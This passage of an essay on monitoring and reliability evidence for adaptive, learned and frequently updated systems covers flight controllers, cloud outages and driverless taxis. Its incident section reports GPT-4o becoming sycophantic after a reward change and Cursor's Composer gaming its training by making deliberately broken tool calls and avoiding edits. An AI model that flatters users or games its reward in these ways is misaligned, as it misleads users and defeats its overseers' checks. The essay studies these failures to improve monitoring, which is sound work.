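At −1.5, the loop would have become unstable if its gain had dropped by 18% without adaptation, or by 44% with it. The extra delay it could tolerate increased less, from about 0.15 to 0.21 seconds, because adaptation also made the loop faster.

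These margins describe an aircraft whose network weights have stopped changing. Phase margin has no meaning for a loop that keeps changing, so Bosworth calculated it from the average weights during a frequency sweep, in which the pilot moves the stick back and forth faster and faster. But when a pilot repeated the sweep at −1.5 without resetting the network, the weights kept changing and one reached its limit. Although the aircraft then followed its reference model more closely, the loop gain had risen, the margin at high frequencies had shrunk, and a resonance was appearing at about 15 radians per second.

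The mechanism resembles the one in the Rohrs counterexample. An aircraft can't follow a very fast stick movement, so an error remains whatever the gain, and the program keeps changing the weights to try to remove it. The program doesn't measure the stability margin, so it reacts to a lost margin only when the aircraft starts to oscillate. Pilots don't normally fly frequency sweeps, but Bosworth notes that gusts or an abrupt manoeuvre to avoid a collision might have a similar effect.

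### Side effects for the pilots

In a second set of tests, the engineers froze the left half of the horizontal tail. The two halves move separately and control both pitch and roll, so pulling the stick back now rolled the aircraft more than it pitched it. Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on a scale from 1 (best) to 10.

The first time one of the pilots flew with this fault, without adaptation, he rated it 6 and 5. Later, again without adaptation, he gave the same fault two 3s. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, explain that the pilots had learned to move the stick diagonally, apparently without noticing. That left the network little to improve, and it makes comparisons of ratings with and without adaptation hard to interpret. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, in *Development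 and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, suggest using guest pilots who have not practised on the smaller faults.

With the network switched on, the pitch response generally improved, but the other pilot ran into a roll oscillation that his own corrections sustained. He rated fine control in roll at 7 for two of the three versions of the fault. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation to a weight that fed roll signals into the pitch commands. In their model of the aircraft, moving a second weight from the −0.15 measured in flight to its limit of −0.5 cancelled this effect and restored a normal roll response, with no apparent drawback. The program never made this change because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone, even during the oscillation. A smaller dead zone would have let the program respond, but would also have made the program adapt to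 errors that don't matter.

In a harder task, tracking a target through a 3 g turn, the network made the aircraft more prone to pitch oscillations when half the tail was frozen. It did better with the canard fault. At a multiplier of −0.5, the network improved one pilot's rating for oscillation in formation flight from 4 to 1, the rating he gave the undamaged aircraft. But that fault was milder in the air than the simulator had predicted, so the network had less to correct.

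The network ran on a single computer with no backup, and a monitor in the flight-critical computer, which Bomben and colleagues call a floating limiter, checked its commands. The monitor has fixed outer bounds and disconnects the network at once if a command crosses them. Inside the bounds, a narrower window moves slowly to centre itself on the current command. If the window reaches 5 units either side and moves at 1 unit per second, a quick command of 3 units passes unchanged, and so does a slow climb to 15 units. A sudden jump to 15 is held at the edge of the window, and the monitor disconnects the network if the command persists.

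The limiter caused no needless disconnections in normal flying and a few when the pilots flew aggressively. It uses no model of the aircraft, so its check stays valid however the aircraft changes. But it lets slow changes through by design, so the limits on the weights had to stop a slow rise in gain.

The engineers also wanted an onboard monitor for structural loads, since an aircraft with a frozen tail surface moves its other surfaces in unusual combinations. The loads model needed more memory than the flight computer had, so they restricted the tests to manoeuvres with predicted loads below 70% of the design limit. Aileron loads still reached 84% a few times. Bomben and colleagues concluded that the model would not have been accurate enough anyway. They had to adjust its limits after the first flights to fit the measurements, and if the model had run on board, each adjustment would have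 meant changing and retesting the flight software.

They also report that the design took a lot of tuning, often in the simulator with a pilot, and say this contradicts the promise of robustness to unforeseen failures.

### A fallback that waits until the last moment

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a fallback controller for a pilot who may have passed out in a hard turn or lost track of which way is up. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed it with Lockheed Martin, says it uses GPS and a digital terrain map. The system scans the terrain around the aircraft's projected path and starts a recovery at the last moment when it can still avoid the ground. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes the recovery as rolling the wings level and pulling up.

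Suppose a jet dives at 200 m/s, 30° below the horizon, and needs one second to roll level. It loses 100 m in that second. If it then pulls 5 g at constant speed, it loses a further

(v²/g) · ln((5 − cos 30°)/(5 − 1)) ≈ 134 m,

so the recovery has to start about 235 m above the ground, plus a margin. If the jet carries a heavy load and can pull only 4 g, the height rises to about 280 m. A system that still assumed 5 g would need a margin of more than 40 m to avoid the ground. The guarantee also needs a correct position and a map that contains whatever is in the way.

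The system acts late to avoid impeding the pilot. Its designers ranked their requirements: do no harm, then do not impede the pilot, then prevent collisions. A pilot who intends to pull up at 300 m never notices a system that acts at 250 m. A system that acted at 400 m would save slightly more aircraft whose pilots were unconscious, but it would keep interrupting pilots who fly low on purpose, and they would want to switch it off.

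F-16 squadrons have flown with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System since 2014, and F-35s have had it since 2019. In an early count, Air & Space Forces Magazine credited it with saving four pilots, and Air Force counts from the early 2020s put the number at about a dozen. These recoveries from actual dives are better evidence than any proof that the fallback works on the aircraft itself.

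To calculate a success rate from these saves, we would also need the number of crashes that the system should have prevented but didn't. To judge its drawbacks, we would need the number of pull-ups it made when the pilot was in no danger. Estimates of the size of the problem also differ. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses to flying into the ground, while the Air Force Research Laboratory attributes about half of all F-16 losses to it. Both attribute 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to it. The loss percentages may cover different aircraft or different years.

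The fallback also changes. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that the F-16 version is still being expanded and upgraded, so some of the saves came from software versions that are no longer in use.

### Learned controllers behind fixed limits

The X-62A is an F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight controllers. In December 2022, neural networks trained by trial and error in simulated dogfights began flying it. The programme, run with the research agency DARPA, made 21 flights by September 2023 (DefenseScoop, 2024) and ended with a dogfight against a human-piloted F-16. Over those flights the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*), or nearly 5,000 lines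 per flight.

Shield AI, one of the companies involved, explains why in *Autonomy for the World*. Engineers revised the controllers from one flight to the next, and simulation did not match real flight exactly. In early flights the controller closed in too aggressively for a gun shot. Pilots suggested tying closing speed to distance, the engineers built that rule into the training, and later flights were more precise and safer. The company's account gives no figures for this improvement.

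The X-62A has safety trips, which monitor over 200 limits on the aircraft's state. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and hands it to a safety pilot. Engineers had proved this system in the late 1990s, and The Air Current reports that they did not change it when they installed the learned controllers. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, told the publication that the programme rated every test "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16. The rating was a judgement by experienced people, not a measured rate.

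As in the Simplex architecture, the protection doesn't depend on how the experimental controller works, so twenty years of evidence for the limits still applied when neural networks were introduced. The limits can't prevent a collision with another aircraft, so the programme relied on minimum distances and on safety pilots who could disconnect the controller. The pilots never had to do so in the dogfights. Kohler reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Covering 2,000 feet at that speed takes 1.1 seconds, which leaves a safety pilot very little time to correct a mistake.

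The aircraft has since tested a smoother kind of protection. In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues flew a program that mixes the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre, a 180° turn at constant altitude. The program continually simulates the backup turn from the present state and takes h, the closest that the turn would come to any limit. The aircraft then receives

(1 − λ) · (pilot's command) + λ · (backup command), with λ = e^(−βh),

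where β sets how sharply the backup takes over. Far from a limit λ is near 0 and the pilot has full control, and at h = 0 the backup has. Suppose λ = 0.75, the pilot asks for a roll of 40° per second towards a forbidden area, and the backup asks for 20° per second away from it. The result is 0.25 × 40 − 0.75 × 20 = −5, a slow roll away.

A human pilot, not a learned controller, flew the tests and deliberately tried to break the limits. Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points. The aircraft stayed above its minimum altitude and out of the forbidden area, but it exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g. The proof treats the aircraft's response to a g command as a simple lag, N′ = (u − N)/τ, where u is the command and N the actual load. If u never exceeds 4, N can't rise past 4, because N′ is zero or negative when N = 4. The real aircraft has more complicated dynamics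 and overshoots. So whether all 14 test points count as successes depends on whether the property is "never above 4 g" or "never far above 4 g".

In April 2026 the X-62A flew 27 autonomous interceptions of a live aircraft in eight flights, steering by its own infrared sensor. Earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor data. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) also reports that a parallel experiment tested updated safety constraints, which are meant to keep autonomous systems within limits set by the operator. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that the teams finished all ground testing for both experiments within three months. Because engineers update such constraints too, they need new evidence for each version.

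### What a record without failures proves

Suppose that failures come at a constant rate of λ per hour, independently of one another. The probability of none in n hours is e^(−λn), which is 5% when λn is 3.0. So after n hours without a failure we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about

3/n,

because any higher rate would have produced a failure at least 95% of the time. If there has been one failure, the 3 becomes 4.7.

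The same reasoning applies to separate trials. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) describes the X-62A's interceptions as successful. If all 27 succeeded and were independent trials of one version, the failure probability could be as high as 10.5% at 95% confidence. Under the same assumptions, the figure for the 14 test points of Singletary and colleagues is 19%.

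Aviation engineers commonly aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing that rate with 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles running 24 hours a day accumulates 8.76 million hours a year, so it would need about 340 years.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument about flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from the lengthening intervals between failures as programmers remove faults, but extrapolating to such low rates still takes far too much testing. The other is to run several separately written programs and vote on their outputs. If two programs failed independently, each once in 100,000 hours, they would very rarely fail together. But experiments had found that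 separate teams make some of the same mistakes, and measuring how often programs fail together takes as long as testing one program to the same level of reliability.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by asking what a record implies about the future. Take an assessor who starts with no view about λ and considers all values equally plausible. After t hours without failure, the assessor's probability that the system will survive another s hours is

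t/(t + s).

If a system has run for a year without failure, that evidence alone gives it an even chance of failing in the next year, and the same holds for any other length of time. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that a proof or a careful development process can justify a more favourable starting belief, but doubted that it could close a gap of several powers of ten between the reliability that testing can show and the reliability required.

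All these calculations assume that someone notices and counts every failure. Thompson and Welsh's *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* reports two persistent failures of the X-15's adaptive controller in 65 flights. Turbulence or the pilot's stick movements could also push the controller's gain to the wrong value without any part failing, but the paper discusses these cases separately from the failure count.

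### What an update does to the record

The failure rate λ applies to one version of the software in one environment. If a fleet of 1,000 vehicles receives a new version every week and no evidence carries over between versions, each version collects at most 168,000 hours. Even with no failures, this supports a rate of only 1.8 per 100,000 hours, about 18,000 times higher than one per billion hours. Ten years of operation without failures would not lower this figure.

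It would be excessive to discard ten years of evidence because of a small correction to the software, and Bayesian methods can keep part of it. A simple one is the power prior, which Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen described in 2000. It counts each hour on an old version as only a fraction a of an hour. If every update applies the same discount again, the evidence in a long record adds up to

168,000 × (1 + a + a² + …) = 168,000/(1 − a) hours.

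With a = 0.9, the total equals ten weeks, and the bound improves tenfold to 1.8 failures per million hours. Running the fleet longer cannot improve it further. A bound of one failure per billion hours would require a to be about 0.99994, which assumes that an update has almost no effect on safety.

Another approach is to assign a probability to an update doing harm. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the old version meets its target, and 99% sure that any given update doesn't raise the failure rate. After one update, the assessor can still be at least 94% sure that the system meets its target. After a year of weekly updates, that minimum falls to 43%, or to just under 90% if the assessor is 99.9% sure of each update.

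The operating record can supply either number only for frequent failures. Suppose an update raises the rate of fatal accidents tenfold, from one in 100 million hours to one in 10 million. The expected number of such accidents across the fleet would then be 0.017 a week, so a week would almost certainly pass without one. A history of 200 updates with no visible harm is therefore weak evidence about whether any of them made rare accidents more frequent.

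Littlewood, Strigini and two colleagues showed in 2020 that even when developers are certain a new version is better, they cannot use the old version's record as their starting belief about the new one. Suppose the old record leaves a 10% chance that the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 hours and a 90% chance that it is 1 in 100,000, and the requirement is 1 in 10,000. The new version then runs for 1,000 hours without failure. A program with the worse rate would do so with probability 37%, so starting from the old belief, the chance that the new version misses its requirement falls from 10% to about 4%. But if the update improved the worse rate to 1 in 5,000, which still misses the requirement, a program with that rate would pass the test with probability 82%, and the chance that the new version misses its requirement would be 8.4%. The calculation that ignored the improvement was too optimistic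 because a partly corrected fault is harder to find in testing.

Engineers can avoid some of the difficulty by keeping one part fixed, as on the X-62A. Suppose a fallback controller fails once in 10,000 activations and the changing software needs it once in 1,000 hours. If the two are unrelated, accidents happen once in 10 million hours. The fallback's record still applies after an update because its code is the same. The fleet would have about 168 activations a week, enough to measure their rate again after each update. If an update makes the software need the fallback every 10 hours, the accident rate rises a hundredfold, but operators will find out within a day. This argument assumes that the new activations are no harder for the fallback to handle than the old ones, and an update can make them harder.

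### A driverless fleet's record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes its mileage and crash data. It reported 127 million miles without a human driver through September 2025. By its own comparison with human drivers in the same areas, its cars had about 80% fewer crashes that injured someone and about 90% fewer that caused a serious injury.

Deaths are much rarer. American drivers have about 1.2 or 1.3 per 100 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes, 127 million miles would show only that their death rate is below 2.4 per 100 million, about twice the human rate. Showing with 95% confidence that a fleet's death rate is no higher than 1.25 per 100 million takes 240 million miles without a death, if all those miles count as one system's.

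But those miles come from many software versions. The fleet had reported 96 million miles through June 2025 and was covering about 2.4 million a week. Suppose a version stays in service for a month and drives 10 million miles without a fatal crash. Its record then bounds the fatal crash rate at 30 per 100 million miles, about 24 times the human rate. With the discount a = 0.9 for each monthly update, the record across all versions counts as at most 100 million miles, so the bound is no lower than 3 per 100 million.

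Injury crashes are frequent enough to judge a single version. Suppose human drivers on the same streets would have 4 per million miles and the fleet has 0.8. In its month, the version has about 8 such crashes where human drivers would have had 40. Allowing for chance, its true rate is below about 1.4 per million miles with 95% confidence, using no data from earlier versions. Extending this result to deaths assumes that what prevents ordinary injuries also prevents fatal crashes, and the fleet has not yet driven enough miles to test that assumption for one version. The human and fleet rates must also come from the same streets. When the fleet enters a new city or drives in snow for the first time, data from earlier miles apply only as far as the new conditions resemble the old ones.

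## Incident reports from systems that changed in service

Incident reports reconstruct individual failures in detail, which operating records of failure rates don't do. The six cases below concern an experimental aircraft, two cloud services, two language models and a fleet of driverless cars. In each, something changed in service, and an assumption that had worked until then turned out to be false. Most of the reports come from the operators and describe what their monitors detected, so we can ask which property the monitors should have checked.

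### The X-15 flight of 15 November 1967

NASA and the US Air Force flew three X-15 rocket aircraft between 1959 and 1968. Only the X-15-3 had an adaptive controller, the MH-96. Moving the tail has almost no effect in the thin air at high altitude and a strong effect lower down, so a controller needs a high gain at high altitude and a low gain at low altitude. The MH-96 set its gain without measuring the air. It raised the gain until the control signal began to oscillate slightly, a sign that the loop was close to instability, and lowered it when the oscillation passed a preset size.

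This method assumes that too high a gain always causes an oscillation the controller can detect. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how this assumption failed. The actuators could move the tail at no more than 26° per second, so at half a cycle per second the tail couldn't follow sinusoidal swings of more than 8.3° either way. Beyond that it lagged behind its commands, which made the loop less stable. Large commands could also saturate the electronics and hide the small oscillation, and the MH-96 then raised the gain when it should have lowered it. Pitch and roll shared the same tail surfaces, so a saturated pitch command left no movement for roll. On two flights, the aircraft was briefly uncontrollable in roll.

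Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reconstruct the fatal flight from the pilot's radio conversation with the ground. An electrical disturbance slightly degraded control at 85,000 feet. The heading began to drift, and at the peak altitude of 266,000 feet the aircraft pointed 15° to the right of its path. It turned further on the way down and entered a spin at Mach 5. The pilot, Major Michael Adams, recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet but was upside down in a dive at Mach 4.7. The MH-96 began to oscillate and prevented further recovery. The aircraft broke apart at about 65,000 feet, and Adams died.

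Dydek and colleagues focused on the controller. In a simulation of the aircraft and the MH-96, they modeled the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted, paused at about 15°, spun and oscillated, much like the real one. When they replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller that has a stability proof, the simulated aircraft completed the flight despite the same fault. They concluded that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with this controller.

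The simulation doesn't fully support that conclusion. The 80% loss could produce most of the sequence, but nobody measured such a loss on the day. The modern controller's design accounts for exactly this kind of fault. The simulation also replaced the pilot with a simple program that steers towards the planned speed and altitude and can't become disoriented or misread an instrument. The simulation didn't reproduce the recovery from the spin, probably because Adams used techniques that the program lacked.

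Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) give more weight to the pilot's situation in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*. They argue that failures of electrical power, flight control and instruments disturbed the aircraft's motion and strongly affected the pilot's decisions, and that oversights in the interface design contributed. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* traces the electrical disturbance to an experiment on board. According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, the original investigation also found that vertigo contributed, which would explain why Adams didn't notice the drift. The cockpit offered little protection against such a mistake, since one bar on the main attitude instrument could show either sideslip or heading error, depending on a switch.

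If Dydek and colleagues are right, a better adaptation law would have saved the aircraft. If Orr and colleagues are right, it might not have, because the controller would still have followed the pilot's mistaken commands. According to the 1971 report, the saturation occurred immediately after the aircraft recovered from the spin, so the MH-96's behaviour explains the break-up better than it explains the spin.

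The MH-96's monitors checked for failed electronics, but a loop can saturate with every component working. A check that the tail never stays at its maximum speed for more than half a second would have raised an alarm on the two earlier flights, when the consequences were still harmless. On the last flight it would have raised one only in the dive, which was too late. A check that the heading stays within 10° of the flight path would have raised an alarm at the top of the flight, and in the simulation the drift reached 15° more than two minutes before the dive. The accident board recommended a heading display for the control room so that people on the ground could make this check.

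### Two automated processes and one address record

Many AWS services depend on DynamoDB, a database that AWS runs. Programs find it through the domain name system (DNS), which translates a name into network addresses. The machines behind the name change constantly, so AWS updates the address records automatically. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how this automation caused an outage that began at 11:48 PM Pacific time on 19 October 2025 and lasted more than 14 hours.

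A program called the Planner regularly produces plans that list which load balancers should receive traffic and the share for each. Three independent copies of a second program, the Enactor, apply the plans, so updates continue if one copy fails. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied.

Suppose the plans are numbered. Enactor A checks that plan 100 is newer than the one in force and starts to apply it, but unusual delays slow it down. Meanwhile, Enactor B applies plan 140 to every address record, then begins a clean-up that deletes plans much older than its own. Just then, A writes plan 100 over plan 140 in DynamoDB's main record for the region. The clean-up deletes plan 100, and every address in the record disappears. The deletion also prevented every Enactor from applying a new plan, so people had to repair the system.

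The check assumed that applying a plan is quick, so that what was true at the start is still true at the last write. Three safety properties would each have caught the fault:

- A record never goes back to an older plan.
- The clean-up never deletes a plan in use.
- The main record is never empty.

A program can also enforce all three by checking them before each write or deletion and refusing any that would violate them. AWS's engineers took 50 minutes to identify the DNS records as the source of the failure and restored them by 2:25 AM.

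### Overload that outlasts its cause

The outage continued after the records were restored. EC2, AWS's virtual machine service, uses a manager program that must hold a lease, or short-term registration, on each physical server. The manager checks in with each server every few minutes, and these checks depend on DynamoDB. By the time the database came back, leases across the fleet had expired, and the manager tried to renew them together. The renewals took so long that they timed out, and each timeout added more work to the queue. AWS calls this congestive collapse, and its engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 AM they limited the incoming work and began restarting selected machines, which cleared the queues. The manager had all its leases back by 5:28 AM, three hours after the records were restored.

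Engineers call such an overload metastable, because the system stays overloaded after the trigger has disappeared. Suppose a service can process 1,000 requests per second and normally receives 700. Each client waits one second for an answer, then retries once. A fault stops all processing for ten seconds, leaving about 13,300 requests waiting, including retries. The service then returns to full speed, but it processes requests in order, so every answer arrives after the client has given up. Every client therefore retries, which raises the load to 1,400 requests per second. The queue grows by 400 requests per second, although the fault is over and demand has not risen.

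The service handles the same 700 requests easily if it starts without a queue. With one retry per request, it can either keep up or stay overloaded at any demand between 500 and 1,000. Below 500, even a doubled load is within capacity, and above 1,000 the service is overloaded even without retries.

A monitor that reads only demand and capacity therefore gets the same values in the healthy state and the overloaded one. The property "no request waits longer than its client does" holds in the healthy state and fails in the overloaded one. If the service discards every request more than a second old, it spends nearly all its capacity on answers that arrive in time. At a load of 1,400 it answers 1,000, so only about 200 of the 700 new requests fail at the first attempt. The load then falls to 900, within capacity, and the overload ends.

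Clients can also break the loop. If they stop retrying, the queue shrinks by 300 requests per second and clears in about 45 seconds. The retry budget in AWS's client libraries has this effect, since a client whose requests all fail uses up its 500 tokens after 35 retries. Here adaptation prevents the failure, but only in clients that use such a budget.

The delays then disrupted another automatic system, AWS's load balancers, which regularly check the machines behind them and remove any that fail. That morning, AWS was putting new machines into service before their network settings had arrived, so some checks failed even though the machines were healthy. The balancers repeatedly removed machines and restored them at the next successful check. This extra work slowed the checks, which triggered an automatic response that took whole groups of machines out of service. AWS's monitoring detected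 the problem at 6:52 AM. At 9:36 AM the engineers restored the lost capacity by disabling the automatic response.

This was a monitor with a fallback, and it failed because working machines had started to fail its checks. AWS decided to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when checks fail. The limit does not depend on why they fail, so it holds even when the checks are wrong.

### A file that outgrew its limit

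Cloudflare's network carries traffic for many websites and filters out attacks. One of its machine-learning models scores how likely each request is to come from a bot, an automated program. The model reads a file listing its inputs, called features, and Cloudflare regenerates this file every five minutes to keep up with new kinds of bot.

At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, as Cloudflare (2025) reports, engineers changed the permissions in the database that produces the file. The query that builds the list didn't name the database it should read, because until then it could see only one. After the change it could see a second and returned duplicate rows. The software that handles each request had reserved memory for 200 features and normally used about 60. The new file contained more than 200, and the software crashed. (Cloudflare's figures leave a gap here. It describes the file as doubling,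 or slightly more, but 60 features would have to more than triple to pass the limit.)

Customer errors began at 11:28, an automated test detected them at 11:31, and engineers began investigating a minute later, but they did not stop the bad files until 14:24. Cloudflare was changing the permissions gradually across the database's machines, so every five minutes the query produced a good file or a bad one, depending on where it ran. The network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers suspected an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, also happened to fail at the same time. Debugging software worsened the problem by using a large amount of computing power to add information to each uncaught error.

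An error count would also have missed part of the damage. Customers on an older version of the software saw no error pages, but that version gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that block bots turned away many human visitors.

A check before publication would have stopped the file. It would verify that the file lists at most 200 features, none of them twice, and keep the previous file if either condition failed. Cloudflare's later post, *Code Orange* (2025), identifies another missing safeguard. The company released new software in stages, first to its own employees and then to growing shares of customers, and reversed a release automatically if measurements got worse. Configuration files skipped these stages and reached the whole network within seconds. A second configuration change, on 5 December, interrupted service for 28% of the applications behind the network for about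 25 minutes.

The file was exempt from staged release because attackers change their methods quickly. But a file that crashes the software reading it does so immediately, so a one-minute trial on 1% of the machines would have caught the fault and left four minutes of each five-minute cycle for the full release. Cloudflare has since built a tool that applies staged release, monitoring and automatic reversal to configuration by default.

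Cloudflare's recovery also shows that the rule "never go back to an older version" is too strict in general, although it would have protected AWS. Engineers fixed the network by inserting an older file that they knew was good. A monitor enforcing the rule would have blocked this repair unless the engineers had given the old contents a new version number. Cloudflare then had a milder form of the AWS problem. From 14:40 to 15:30, a backlog of customers' login attempts and retries overloaded its control panel until the company added capacity.

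### An update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the language model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version ran without crashing, but it was more sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had recognized the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

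OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training makes answers more likely if they score well on a weighted mixture of rewards. The update it describes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI had judged each change beneficial alone, but its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

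Suppose an honest answer gets 0.8 from the main reward and 0.6 from users, while a flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval has weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the honest answer scores 0.8 − 0.2w and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.3w. The flattering answer scores higher once w exceeds 0.4. Three changes that each add 0.15 to the effective weight would pass if tested separately, but together they raise w from 0 to 0.45.

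The update had passed OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. Both the new reward and the user trial relied on the assumption that users approve of answers that are good for them. The trial couldn't test this assumption because it measured approval too, much as a monitor can miss a controller's error when both depend on the same dirty sensor.

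OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. A suitable property, defined over pairs of runs, is that the model gives the same verdict on a business plan whether the user presents it as their own or as a competitor's. No model will satisfy this every time, so engineers would compare how often the old and new versions violate it. If the old version changes its verdict in 10% of 1,000 such pairs and the new one in 15%, the difference is more than three times its standard error, and they could hold back the release. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests and decided to let doubts about a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good.

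### A model retrained every five hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its models on users' reactions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes the reward for Tab, a model that suggests the programmer's next edit. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion scores 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p is above 25%. The model therefore learns to show nothing when acceptance is less likely than that. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. The number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so nearly all the suggestions that disappeared were unwanted.

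A zero reward for staying silent is useful in Tab, but the same incentive caused trouble in Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor can release a retrained Composer as often as every five hours. Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls, and the training program originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. If success earns 1 and failure earns −1, a task with a 40% chance of success earns −0.2 on average, while a broken call earns 0. This design relied on the discarded examples being harmless noise, but the model could influence which examples were discarded.

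Composer later learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor's monitoring caught a sharp fall in the share of responses that contained an edit, and the engineers changed the reward. Checking that this share stays near its usual level doesn't show whether any single answer is good, but it works because the model can't exploit the loophole without changing the share. A similar limit on the share of discarded examples would have exposed the broken calls.

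Jackson and colleagues argue that a model trained this way is less able to cheat undetected, because real users notice bad results, whereas a simulated benchmark records a higher score. Their argument depends on the reward capturing what users want. In the GPT-4o case, users' ratings partly rewarded the fault. Cursor also measures whether an edit stays in the user's code, which is harder to achieve by briefly pleasing the user. In a controlled comparison, retraining raised that measure by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied replies by 3.13%. Automated tests check each new version before release, but they can catch only what their designers thought to measure, and a version may be in service for only five hours.

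### When many cars ask for help at once

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may first ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and it waits in place for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

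Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that 829 vehicles were in the affected area between noon and 11 PM. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, not all of them at dark signals, and the car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops. Waymo detected dark signals as early as noon, but requests rose far above their normal level only from about 5 PM. The company suspended service at 5:55 PM.

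SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that the stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, one of them at the substation. City staff called Waymo's emergency line 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. SFCTA's figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis appears to count stops rather than vehicles, since some cars stopped more than once.

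Asking a person for help is a reasonable fallback for one car. If each of the 829 cars needed a minute of help once every two hours, at unrelated times, seven assistants would be busy on average, and more than 20 would almost never be needed at once. Waymo has about 70. But if a power cut made a third of the cars, about 276, ask at once, the assistants would need four minutes to answer them all, and roughly half the cars would wait more than two minutes. Cars waiting in a junction also block others, which may then need help, so the backlog can create more requests, as retries do.

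The power cut made the fallback both more necessary and more likely to fail, so the two could not be treated as unrelated. Stopping also protects one car better than it protects a city. In the comment *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, legal scholar Smith argues that the industry's definition of a safe stopped state needs a minimum standard, so that pausing in a live traffic lane wouldn't automatically qualify.

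The published figures don't fully explain the backlog. The 7,000 crossings averaged about 11 a minute over the 11 hours, which 70 people could have handled even if each crossing took a full minute of help. The requests may have come in bunches, taken longer, or competed with demands from other places. Smith also suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause far longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that he saw a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software.

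Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, when the fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. The assumption that the requests would be few and scattered became false partly because the fleet grew. The deadline property "every request gets an answer within one minute" would have failed soon after 5 PM. A count of cars meeting dark signals would have given a warning hours earlier. Waymo has added an alert for sudden rises in requests, and it can now mark a region as blacked out so that the cars there ask less often.

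The second change removes a human check, so its safety depends on how well the cars cross dark signals alone. If none of the 7,000 crossings went wrong, the failure rate is below about 1 in 2,300 at 95% confidence, but a person confirmed some of those crossings. KQED reports that a city supervisor asked about another traffic breakdown involving driverless cars on 4 July 2026.

### Failures and rescues that nobody counts

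The right property to check is easy to name after an accident, when the cause is known. Before the accident, the engineers would have had to choose it from thousands, and each check they added could have raised false alarms or caused damage itself, as AWS's health checks did.

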